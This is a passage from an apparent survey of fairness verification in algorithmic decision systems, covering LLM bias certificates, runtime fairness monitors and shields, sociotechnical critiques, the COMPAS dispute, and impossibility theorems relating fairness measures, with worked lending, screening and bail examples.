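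LLMCert-B has no such comparison. Its certificates are valid estimates of how often the detector finds bias, but they do not show that the demographic detail caused that bias. An auditor could issue a second certificate for pairs of paraphrases and compare the two, though 50 samples would be too few. If seven of the 50 pairs differ, the interval runs from 6% to 27%, so a substantial gender effect could go undetected.

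The certificates also leave out the direction of the bias. For a prompt about automation, Mistral's and Gemini's responses demeaned women while GPT-4's demeaned men, and both lower the score in the same way. Yang and colleagues' analysis of the biographies does measure direction, but it needs the model's internal probabilities, which owners of closed models may not provide.

### A monitor that can look at any time

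A runtime monitor tracks a system's real decisions and, for group fairness, keeps a running selection rate for each group with a confidence band around it. As with VeriFair's sampling, the band has to account for repeated checks of the data. Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if its band is probably right at any given moment, and uniformly sound if the band is probably right at all moments simultaneously. If a pointwise sound monitor runs forever, its band is almost certain to be wrong at some point.

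If a group's true selection rate is constant, the uniformly sound band after t decisions is the running rate plus or minus

ε = √( 1.1 [ 2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ) ] / t )

where δ is the permitted probability that the band is ever wrong.

Take a lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. The monitor should raise an alarm when it is 95% confident that the ratio is below 0.8, so each group gets a δ of 0.025. If the running rates match the true ones, the monitor reports the following:

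| Decisions in each group | Band | Group A | Group B | Possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±9.8 points | 50–70% | 30–50% | 0.43–0.99 |
| 5,100 | ±4.4 points | 56–64% | 36–44% | 0.55–0.80 |
| 10,000 | ±3.2 points | 57–63% | 37–43% | 0.58–0.76 |

The alarm goes off after about 5,100 decisions in each group. A band valid for only one planned look would trigger it after about 1,100.

By the time the alarm goes off, the lender has approved about 400 fewer members of group B than it would have at a ratio of 0.8. Such losses before detection are the main drawback of replacing advance proof with monitoring. A smaller disparity takes longer to detect. In the hiring example with the less experienced women, where the ratio is 0.75, the alarm would take about 13,000 applicants of each sex, more than many employers will ever have. Detection is also slower when one group is small. If group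 B makes up a tenth of the lender's applicants, the alarm comes after about 25,000 applications in total, compared with 10,200 when the groups are the same size.

### When the rates change

The formula assumes constant selection rates, but changing conditions are one of the main reasons to monitor. Suppose the lender approves 60% of both groups for the first 10,000 decisions in each, then lowers group B's rate to 40%. The ratio of the running rates stays above 0.8 for another 15,000 decisions in group B because the earlier decisions still count. A monitor could use only recent decisions, but its band would be wider.

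Cano and colleagues show that if a system can change its behaviour at any time and in any way, no monitor can determine its long-run selection rate from its past decisions. The monitor can still report exactly what has happened so far, but predicting future behaviour requires assumptions about how the system changes.

Henzinger and colleagues make such assumptions for an outside monitor that receives each loan applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the applicant's credit score. They assume that the process has settled into a steady pattern, and that the monitor is given an upper limit on the process's mixing time, which is roughly how long its starting point continues to affect its behavior. The limit keeps the monitor from drawing conclusions too early. If a system approves 90% of applicants for a long time and then 10% for an equally long time, a simple monitor may report a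 rate of 90% with high confidence when the long-run rate is 50%.

This protection requires much more data. For a selection rate at a single moment, the band is 3√τ times as wide as it would be with a constant rate, where τ is the limit on the mixing time. A monitor with τ = 10 therefore needs 90 times as many decisions for the same precision.

Monitoring equalized odds is even harder because it requires the true outcomes of refused applicants. In their loan example, Cano and colleagues make the usual assumption that the monitor eventually receives these outcomes.

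### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield corrects disparities that a monitor can only report, by reversing some of the system's decisions before they take effect. Early versions were deterministic and did nothing until the running rate was about to leave its permitted range, at which point they took over completely.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a more gradual method. Their shield tracks the gap between two groups' selection rates and compares it with a chosen value, the pivot. It leaves alone any decision that moves the gap towards the pivot, and reverses other decisions with a probability that grows with the gap's distance from the pivot.

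For the lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the gap settles at zero if the probability of reversal at a gap of zero is one in six. The shield then turns a sixth of group A's approvals into refusals and a sixth of group B's refusals into approvals, which brings both approval rates to 50%. Since the shield never intervenes when the gap equals the pivot, the pivot has to lie beyond zero, at a value where group B would have the higher approval rate.

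If the groups are equal in size, the shield reverses one decision in ten. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, the long-run share of reversed decisions is less than the difference between the system's natural gap and the gap at which the shield settles. A system that already meets the target therefore needs almost no correction in the long run.

This correction reverses decisions without regard to applicants' credit records or how likely they are to repay, so someone in group A whom the lender has approved may lose the loan by chance while an applicant with an identical record keeps theirs. A shield can thus equalise selection rates by treating people differently according to their group, while violating individual fairness.

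Cano and colleagues describe their shields as the first to offer both short-term and long-term guarantees. However, the short-term theorem applies only if the system's natural gap is already within the permitted range. This lender's natural gap is 20 points, so the theorem does not apply if the permitted gap is 10 points. If the permitted gap is 25 points, the theorem limits the chance of being outside the range after 5,400 applicants to about 1%.

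The simulations are more encouraging. In one, an advertising system naturally favours one of two companies 65% of the time, and the permitted range is 40% to 60%. The theorem does not cover this case, but violations quickly became rare as long as the shield's settling point was within the range. A simple deterministic shield also stayed within the range, but did not reach the long-run target.

The shield can also estimate an unknown selection rate while it runs, which slows it down slightly. If the rate keeps changing, the shield cannot guarantee a particular long-run value, but a forceful shield can still guarantee a range. With one of the functions that Cano and colleagues tested, a system with a single selection rate would end up between about 43% and 57%, however erratic its decisions were. In the worst case, the shield would have to reverse more than 40% of the decisions.

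### Knowing who belongs to which group

Monitors and shields for group fairness need to know each person's group. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor can work without applicants' credit scores, but it still needs their group membership. Continuous cryptographic checks may be able to hide group records from an outsider, but someone still has to collect them. An employer that has stopped recording applicants' race, perhaps to prevent discrimination, cannot tell from its own decisions whether this worked.

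FairSquare and VeriFair can test the same employer's classifier without data on any applicant's race, because the population model specifies how race relates to the other features. A language-model certificate doesn't need personal records either, since the auditor writes the demographic detail into the prompt. But a monitor needs data about the people in the real population to respond to changes in it.

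## The case that discrimination lies outside the model

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of such a system. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge a model by its decisions, as proofs, statistical certificates and monitors all do. They compare researchers who study the model alone to a company that designs a mobile phone without knowing about data plans, satellites or regulators.

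The criticism comes from inside the field. Sorelle Friedler, one of the 2019 paper's five authors, also co-wrote *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which that paper uses as an example of the approach it criticizes.

### What the abstraction leaves out

Computer scientists often describe a component by its inputs and outputs alone, which makes it easy to reuse. Selbst and colleagues think this abstraction discards information that determines whether a decision is fair.

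The main example is the risk score that many US courts use before a trial. The model produces the score, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep them in jail. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But if the judge follows the score only some of the time, the court is in effect using different cut-offs and the guarantee may be wrong, or even worthless if the judge departs from the score in a biased way.

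Which errors matter most depends on what happens after the decision. If a résumé screen passes a weak candidate, the employer conducts an extra interview, whereas a false alarm about a defendant can keep someone in jail. A fairness measure that suits one setting may therefore be wrong for another, and Selbst and colleagues warn that the label "fair" encourages people to reuse code where its assumptions no longer hold. Repeating the proof with a new population model would not fully answer this objection, because people in the new setting may also have different concerns about fairness.

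Whether a decision is discriminatory can depend on the reason for it. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, even though the outcome is the same. A formula based only on outcomes cannot distinguish these cases. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and developers who build one definition into code take a side without a public process.

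A model can also change the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to aims that are harder to quantify, such as rehabilitation. Verification starts with a finished program, so it cannot show whether the court would do better without one.

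### When satisfying a measure does harm

Other critics accept the mathematical analysis of decisions but think that the usual measures of fairness lead to bad decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel made this case in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues expanded it in a 2023 paper with the same title.

One of their main examples is screening for diabetes. Testing a patient is worthwhile if the chance of finding the disease, multiplied by the benefit of early treatment, exceeds the cost of the test. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 1/50, or 2%. Medical researchers have suggested a threshold of 1.5% for patients of every race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied this threshold to survey data on about 15,000 US adults, using age, body mass index and race to estimate each person's risk:

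| | White Americans | Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 9% | 11% |
| Above the 1.5% threshold | 69% | 81% |
| Above the threshold, among people without diabetes | 67% | 79% |

To achieve statistical parity by screening 75% of both groups, doctors would have to lower the risk threshold to 1% for white Americans and raise it to 2.2% for Asian Americans. This would harm people in both groups, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful test, while some white Americans would take one that was not worth the trouble.

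Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every (in a precise mathematical sense) set of risk distributions, the rule that is best for each patient violates both statistical parity and equality of false positive rates. The rule selects everyone above a single threshold, and the shares of the groups above it are equal only by coincidence.

The theorem concerns exact equality, but verifiers usually allow some tolerance. The ratio of the two screening rates is 69/81, or 0.85, so the recommended rule passes the 80% threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say their criticism also applies in spirit to approximate equality. This is true when groups differ enough in risk, but a tolerance makes the conflict less common.

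In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates does not measure any aspect of fairness.

Individual fairness can do harm too. Libra and Fairify check whether changing a protected attribute, such as race, changes a model's output. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the condition being checked anti-classification. A diabetes score that leaves out race meets it automatically. But Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a 1.5% threshold on the race-blind score corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

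A similar problem arises with sex in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that applies the same cut-off to everyone holds women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that using race or sex also has drawbacks. Race-specific medical scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences, for example, and the law sometimes forbids using such attributes.

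Some causal definitions of fairness have stranger consequences, such as requiring a college to admit students by lottery. Suppose a college must give each applicant the same chance of admission as they would have had if they belonged to another racial group and their test score had changed accordingly. The applicant with the highest chance must then have the same chance as the average of all the people they might have been in the other group, which is possible only if all those people have the highest chance too. If the change of race could have led to any test score, those people include everyone in the other group. Every remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average over that group, so all applicants must have the same chance. This result no longer holds if race shifts every test score by the same fixed amount, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

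In a simulation of a million applicants to a college with room for a quarter of them, any policy that satisfied one of five causal definitions of fairness was worse than some other feasible policy on both academic preparation and diversity. The better policies took race into account directly, which the US Supreme Court barred colleges from doing in 2023.

For cases like screening, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. They warn that the score must use good information. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default equally often whatever their race. The bank could still use the score to refuse creditworthy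 minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

A score can also mislead because it predicts the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that affects millions of patients. US health systems use it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, based on signs of uncontrolled illness.

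The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, not how ill they were. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

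Such a model could be certified even in a case like the following. Suppose a health system has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 200 in each group are seriously ill. Because of unequal access to care, 160 of the ill white patients have high costs, but only 80 of the ill Black patients do. Nobody else has high costs. A model that perfectly predicts high costs selects only those 240 people for extra help.

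When the outcome is high cost, the model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity exactly, and a sound verifier could certify both. It also passes the attribute-change test if race is not an input. When the outcome is serious illness, the true positive rate is 80% for white patients and 40% for Black patients, so the model fails equalized odds.

The real algorithm would probably have passed a test of calibration for cost, though it did not predict cost perfectly. If patients with the same score cost about the same regardless of race, and Black patients receive less care for the same illness, then Black patients must be sicker than white patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues found.

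Statistical parity does not depend on an outcome, so it can protect against a badly chosen one. It does in the invented example, where the selection rates are 16% and 8%, a ratio of 0.5. But it might have missed the problem in the real case. Black patients were 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, and Black people make up a smaller share of the US population. If they also made up a smaller share of the patients in the study, the algorithm selected Black patients at a higher rate than others and would have passed a one-sided ratio test. The disparity appears only when someone compares the selections with patients' needs.

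According to Chicago Booth Review, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%.)

### Equal scores, unequal treatment

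The company also replied that its algorithm was only one of many things health systems consider when choosing patients (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). Albright's study of bail in Kentucky suggests that recommendations matter even when officials have plenty of other information, but that they do not help everyone equally.

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions (The Intercept, 2020). The new policy also recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method stayed the same, and the policy made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use them as a comparison group. For low- and moderate-risk defendants,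 decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

Some of this rise may have come from judges who ignored the scores until the law required them to look. Albright (2025) adjusts for this in a revised version of the paper and finds that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

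The 2024 version also compares Black and white defendants with identical scores. The recommendations helped Black defendants less, so the racial gap in bail decisions widened. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. The racial result calls for some caution because the 2025 version does not mention it in the abstract, introduction or conclusion. However, Albright notes that an earlier study of the same reform also found that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps.

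This kind of gap can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a tool recommends that 60% of each group avoid money bail. In one county, 80 defendants are white and 20 are Black, and the judge follows 90% of these recommendations. In another, those numbers are reversed, and the judge follows half. Both judges set money bail for everyone else. Across the two counties, 49% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants avoid money bail, a ratio of 0.71. A proof that the tool's own selection-rate ratio is 1 would still be correct.

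Kentucky's judges often disregarded the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) presents evidence that judges in Virginia treated defendants of different races differently even when they had the same risk score. The scores come from a tool that the state introduced in 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. It uses factors such as age, employment and criminal record, but not race. The state set the cut-off to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk, and recommends alternatives to jail or prison for those below it. Judges can ignore the recommendation.

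Defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the tool influenced judges. However, fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool affected racial disparities by comparing sentences before and after its introduction, with ineligible defendants as a comparison group. Statewide, they found no evidence that disparities increased, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities did increase in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black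 defendants who had the same scores.

Judges also used their discretion in ways that reduced the tool's effect on young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was four points because judges were often lenient with them. Simulations suggested that full compliance might also have slightly increased racial disparities. A court's decisions can therefore be fairer or less fair than the tool it uses. The later version of the study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other aims.

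### How far the verifiers' reply goes

Defenders of verification can reply that every specification leaves something out, and that the solution is to include more. Selbst and colleagues partly agree. They recommend analysing at least one human or institutional element along with the technology, and stating clearly what a fairness guarantee covers.

Existing verifiers could do some of this. FairSquare and VeriFair accept a population model and a classifier written as programs, so a user could add a program that represents the judge and verify the court's final decisions. The added program would not have to predict exactly what judges do. Suppose a tool recommends releasing equal shares of two groups, and judges release nobody else. If judges follow at least 80% of those recommendations in each group, the selection-rate ratio for the final decisions must be at least 0.8, whichever recommendations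 they reject.

With lower compliance, this kind of guarantee can become useless. If the groups are the same size and judges follow only half of the recommendations overall, the recommendations they reject could all concern one group, and the ratio could be zero. A stronger guarantee would require data on how judges use the tool, which are not available until they start using it. Their behaviour can also change, and Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In such cases, monitoring the court's final decisions is a better check than a proof made in advance.

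Verifiers can also point out that stating an assumption opens it to criticism. A certificate of equalized odds for the health algorithm would have to specify cost as the outcome, and a reader could then ask whether cost is a good measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves found the bias statistically, by comparing the health of patients with the same score. Their study is therefore more an argument for choosing a better outcome than an argument against formal measures.

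But a stated assumption is only useful if someone has the motive and the data to test it. Predicting patients' costs was common practice in the industry, and testing that choice required medical evidence of how ill the patients were. A certificate might even discourage such a test. Selbst and colleagues warn that designers may assume a system is fair once they have built a mathematical definition of fairness into it.

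The third part of the reply is that a proof of unfairness is useful even if a proof of fairness covers too little. Albright's results support this by suggesting that a flawed recommendation can affect people even when an official makes the final decision. But a proof of unfairness is useful only if the measure detects a real problem. The recommended rule for diabetes screening fails both strict statistical parity and the attribute-change test. A verifier could correctly prove both failures, yet a hospital that responded by equalising screening rates or removing race from the score would give some patients worse care.

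## How the definitions of fairness conflict

For most real classifiers, no verifier can prove that every measure of fairness holds, because the measures require incompatible values for the same few numbers. A lender using such a classifier therefore has to choose which measures to have proved.

### One equation for four rates

Chouldechova traced the best-known conflict to an equation that holds for any classifier. Take a group of N loan applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them would repay. If the true positive rate is TPR, the lender approves TPR × pN of these good borrowers. Let v be the predictive value, the share of approved borrowers who repay. For every good loan there are then (1 − v)/v bad ones, so the number of bad loans is

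TPR × pN × (1 − v)/v

Dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants who would default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from counting alone, so no change to the classifier can avoid it.

Suppose 1,200 people apply from each of two groups. The base rate is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. In both groups the true positive rate is 65% and the predictive value is 60%:

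| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 390 | 195 |
| Would default | 600 | 900 |
| Would default and get a loan | 260 | 130 |
| All loans | 650 | 325 |

The false positive rate is 43% in group A (260 of 600) and 14% in group B (130 of 900). The selection rates are 54% and 27%. The classifier therefore passes the tests for predictive parity and equal opportunity but fails those for equalized odds and statistical parity.

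To equalise the false positive rates and keep the predictive value at 60%, the lender would have to violate equal opportunity by approving good borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A, for example 90% of them against 30%.

When base rates differ, a useful classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only by making no bad loans, which few lenders can manage. In that case, v is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. For example, a lender who approved half of the good borrowers in each group and nobody else would satisfy both definitions, despite turning away many people who would have repaid.

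### The COMPAS dispute

A public argument about criminal justice prompted much of this work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found that the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, since defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend about equally often whatever their race. (A positive prediction is the unfavourable one here, so a false positive is someone wrongly labelled high risk.)

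Chouldechova used the same data to show that both sides had their facts right. The data included 6,150 Black and white defendants, and 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and true positive rates are equal for the two groups, the equation gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which widens the gap. Moving the cut-off for "high risk" would not have removed the imbalance, because the imbalance must appear at every cut-off where the tool satisfies predictive parity.

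The imbalance matters if the label affects punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone labelled high risk gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds a year and the gap is 20 percentage points, Black defendants in this category serve about ten weeks more on average than white defendants.

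### The theorem for risk scores

COMPAS produces scores, which the yes-or-no equation covers only after someone has chosen a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for the scores themselves. They consider scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- Within each group, a fraction s of the people with score s have the outcome. This is a strict form of calibration.
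- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a slightly stronger result with an argument that takes only a few lines here. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The last two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. So in each group

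p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − x + y) = 0

If the base rates differ, x must equal 1 + y. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is always right.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction is rare, and equal base rates allow a score to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee that it will. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet them, but that score is useless for telling people apart. The proof also holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a court could not escape the conflict by replacing the tool with judges' own estimates of risk.

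### Adding selection rates

Statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their selection rates differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies statistical parity only if the base rates are equal or it approves good and bad risks equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the second case with a bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply and a tenth of the younger ones repay on time. In both groups, the classifier shortlists 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so it satisfies both measures but does no better than random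 selection.

Bargh and colleagues urge anyone who relies on statistical parity to compare base rates first. The advice is sound but hard to follow. They say statistical parity is popular because it does not require the true outcomes, but calculating base rates requires them.

Statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold for a yes-or-no decision. In the lending example, the lender could approve 360 people from each group, of whom 216 would repay. The selection rate would then be 30% and the predictive value 60% in both groups, but the lender would approve 36% of the good borrowers in group A and 72% of those in group B. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this combination is impossible under a stricter form of predictive parity, which also requires people who were refused to be equally likely to repay in each group. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information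 Decomposition* (2024) quantifies the conflict for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. The violations of statistical parity and of the stricter predictive parity, expressed as amounts of information, add up to a total fixed by the data, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a classifier can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria, however long, and still violate another. Each criterion compares an average across the groups, and two groups can have many of the same averages and still differ. For example, they may have the same average income while one has far more very poor people.

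The paper concludes that no finite checklist can certify fairness. This is true if fairness means that the groups don't differ in any way, but few people would define it that way. The criterion that a classifier violates might concern a difference that nobody considers unfair. The theorem is better evidence that no list of measures is complete than that every classifier is unfair.

### Fair to women as a group, or to each woman

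Albarghouthi and colleagues' test programs for FairSquare show that a model can pass an individual fairness test and still fail a group one. None of their decision trees uses sex, so every tree automatically passes the attribute-change test. But FairSquare proved that the trees with 4, 16 and 44 conditions give women the high salary at less than 85% of the rate for men in both populations where features depend on sex.

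The versions that Albarghouthi and colleagues adjusted in favour of women have the opposite result. The adjusted tree gives a woman who would have received the low salary a 15% chance of the high one, but gives no such chance to a man with the same record. The linear classifier instead has a lower cut-off for women. In the printed code, a woman needs capital gains of about $1,920 to get the high salary, while a man needs about $3,840.

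In the population described by the plain Bayesian network, the new cut-offs give the high salary to about 39% of women and 38% of men, so the program easily passes the group test. But 14% of the women and 9% of the men have capital gains between the two cut-offs, so changing their sex would change their salary. The original linear classifier also used sex, but a man's cut-off was only about a dollar lower than a woman's. Strictly speaking, it also fails the attribute-change test, but the difference affects hardly anyone.

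The tree with 14 conditions passes both tests, though it is not very accurate. A program that gave everybody the high salary would also pass both. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, exclude such trivial solutions by asking whether the most accurate way of achieving statistical parity also satisfies individual fairness.

Suppose two groups of equal size have credit scores with the same spread, but the average is 600 in group A and 560 in group B. Taking 20 points from everyone in group A and giving 20 to everyone in group B equalises the two groups' scores with the least total squared change. If one person in each group started at 570, they end up at 550 and 590. Each point removed from the gap between the groups adds a point to the gap between people in different groups who had the same score.

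Xu and Strohmer prove that the strict form of individual fairness, which limits the difference between two people's results to a multiple of the difference between the people, rules out any such correction. A looser form allows some correction. If it requires only that people less than 5 points apart end up less than 25 points apart, the lender can close 20 of the 40 points between the groups.

The conflict is worse when the groups differ more. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness keeps selection rates close when the groups have similar distributions of features, a result that *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) discusses. When the distributions are far apart, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring similar treatment only within each group, which makes it possible to equalise selection rates between groups. A verifier could check this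 arrangement, but its certificate would not guarantee that a man and a woman with the same record get the same decision.

### Whole groups and their parts

The conflicts between group measures disappear when base rates are equal, but a classifier that satisfies all of those measures can still treat part of a group very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme case than the earlier lender who favoured white women and Black men, and theirs can pass tests based on errors too. The version below has 100 loan applicants in each combination of race and sex, half of whom would repay:

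| | Would repay | Would default | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| White women | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| White men | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Black women | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Whether the lender's applicants are grouped by sex or by race, every group has a selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value of 50%. A verifier could therefore correctly certify statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity between men and women, and between Black and white applicants, even though the lender refuses every Black woman.

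This lender would fail the attribute-change test because changing an applicant's race always changes the decision, though a classifier that reached a similar result through other features might pass.

A proof for the smallest groups also covers the larger ones. If all four combinations have the same selection rate, so do men and women, and the same is true of the other three rates. This is a reason to prove fairness for small groups, but Kearns and colleagues explain why it can't be proved for every possible group. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it gets wrong, if they count as a group, so someone has to decide in advance which combinations of attributes deserve protection.

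Even then, checking all the groups can be hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no fast method always works. As with Justicia, data are less of an obstacle than computing time, but only if each group's disparity is weighted by its size. If the weighted disparity is limited to one percentage point, a group that makes up 2% of the population could have a selection rate 50 points below the average and still pass.

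Splitting people into smaller groups also makes the conflicts between measures worse. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that splitting groups never reduces the largest difference between their base rates and usually increases it. A classifier that nearly satisfies two measures for men and women may be far from satisfying both for all four combinations of race and sex.

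### Settling for approximate equality

Bell and colleagues mainly argue that nobody needs the exact equality that the impossibility theorems assume. Working in steps of one percentage point, they counted the possible combinations in which two groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values all matched within a set tolerance. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

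At a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were more when base rates were near 50% and when the predictive value was high. These results are consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier proof that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues show how far from equal the base rates, or from perfect the prediction, can be.

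In the lending example, better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates. With base rates of 50% and 25%, a true positive rate of 65% and a predictive value of 60%, the false positive rates were 29 points apart. If the predictive value rises to 90%, the rates fall to 7.2% and 2.4%, within five points of each other, and the lender passes on all three of Bell and colleagues' measures.

But defaulters in group A are still three times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. The difference between the two rates hides this because both are small, just as it can hide a large ratio between low selection rates. The selection rates are now 36% and 18%, so their ratio is still 0.5. The approximate solution works partly because it doesn't require statistical parity.

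Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for solutions. The data covered school exams, loans, diabetes, student performance and the US Census Bureau's community survey. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, they looked for a group of people whose selection would meet all three conditions without lowering the predictive value, which they capped at 70%. They found at least one workable selection size for 29 of the 32.

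One of the three failures, on data from a Ukrainian language exam, is odd. The outcome's base rate was 4% for female students and 11% for male students. If both groups had a predictive value of 70% and a true positive rate of 50%, Chouldechova's equation would put their false positive rates less than two percentage points apart, so a tolerance of five points should have been easy to meet. The researchers used samples of the data to keep running times manageable, which may explain the failure, since a single student can shift a group's rate by several points in a small sample.

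The successes call for more caution because the search program had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to select, whereas a lender has to decide before anyone repays. The results show that a fair selection existed in hindsight, not that a classifier could have found it from the applicants' features. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that how to find such a model is still an open question.

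Matsui Smola and Smola provide a limit that applies to any classifier. Take the gap in selection rates and add the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever is larger. The total must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|

where the rates can be those of either group. For a classifier that approves about 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, the minimum is 6 percentage points if the base rates differ by 10, and 15 if they differ by 25. A tolerance of five points on each measure is achievable in the first case and impossible in the second. A developer can do this calculation before training anything. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the minimum, whereas in Bell and colleagues' results higher predictive values made it easier to satisfy several measures together. The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures.

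Another attempted solution is to change the data until the base rates match, but this does not change the base rates among the people who apply, so a certificate based on the altered data would not describe the real applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues equalised the base rates in hiring records. The usual measures then seemed to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

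### What a certificate has to name

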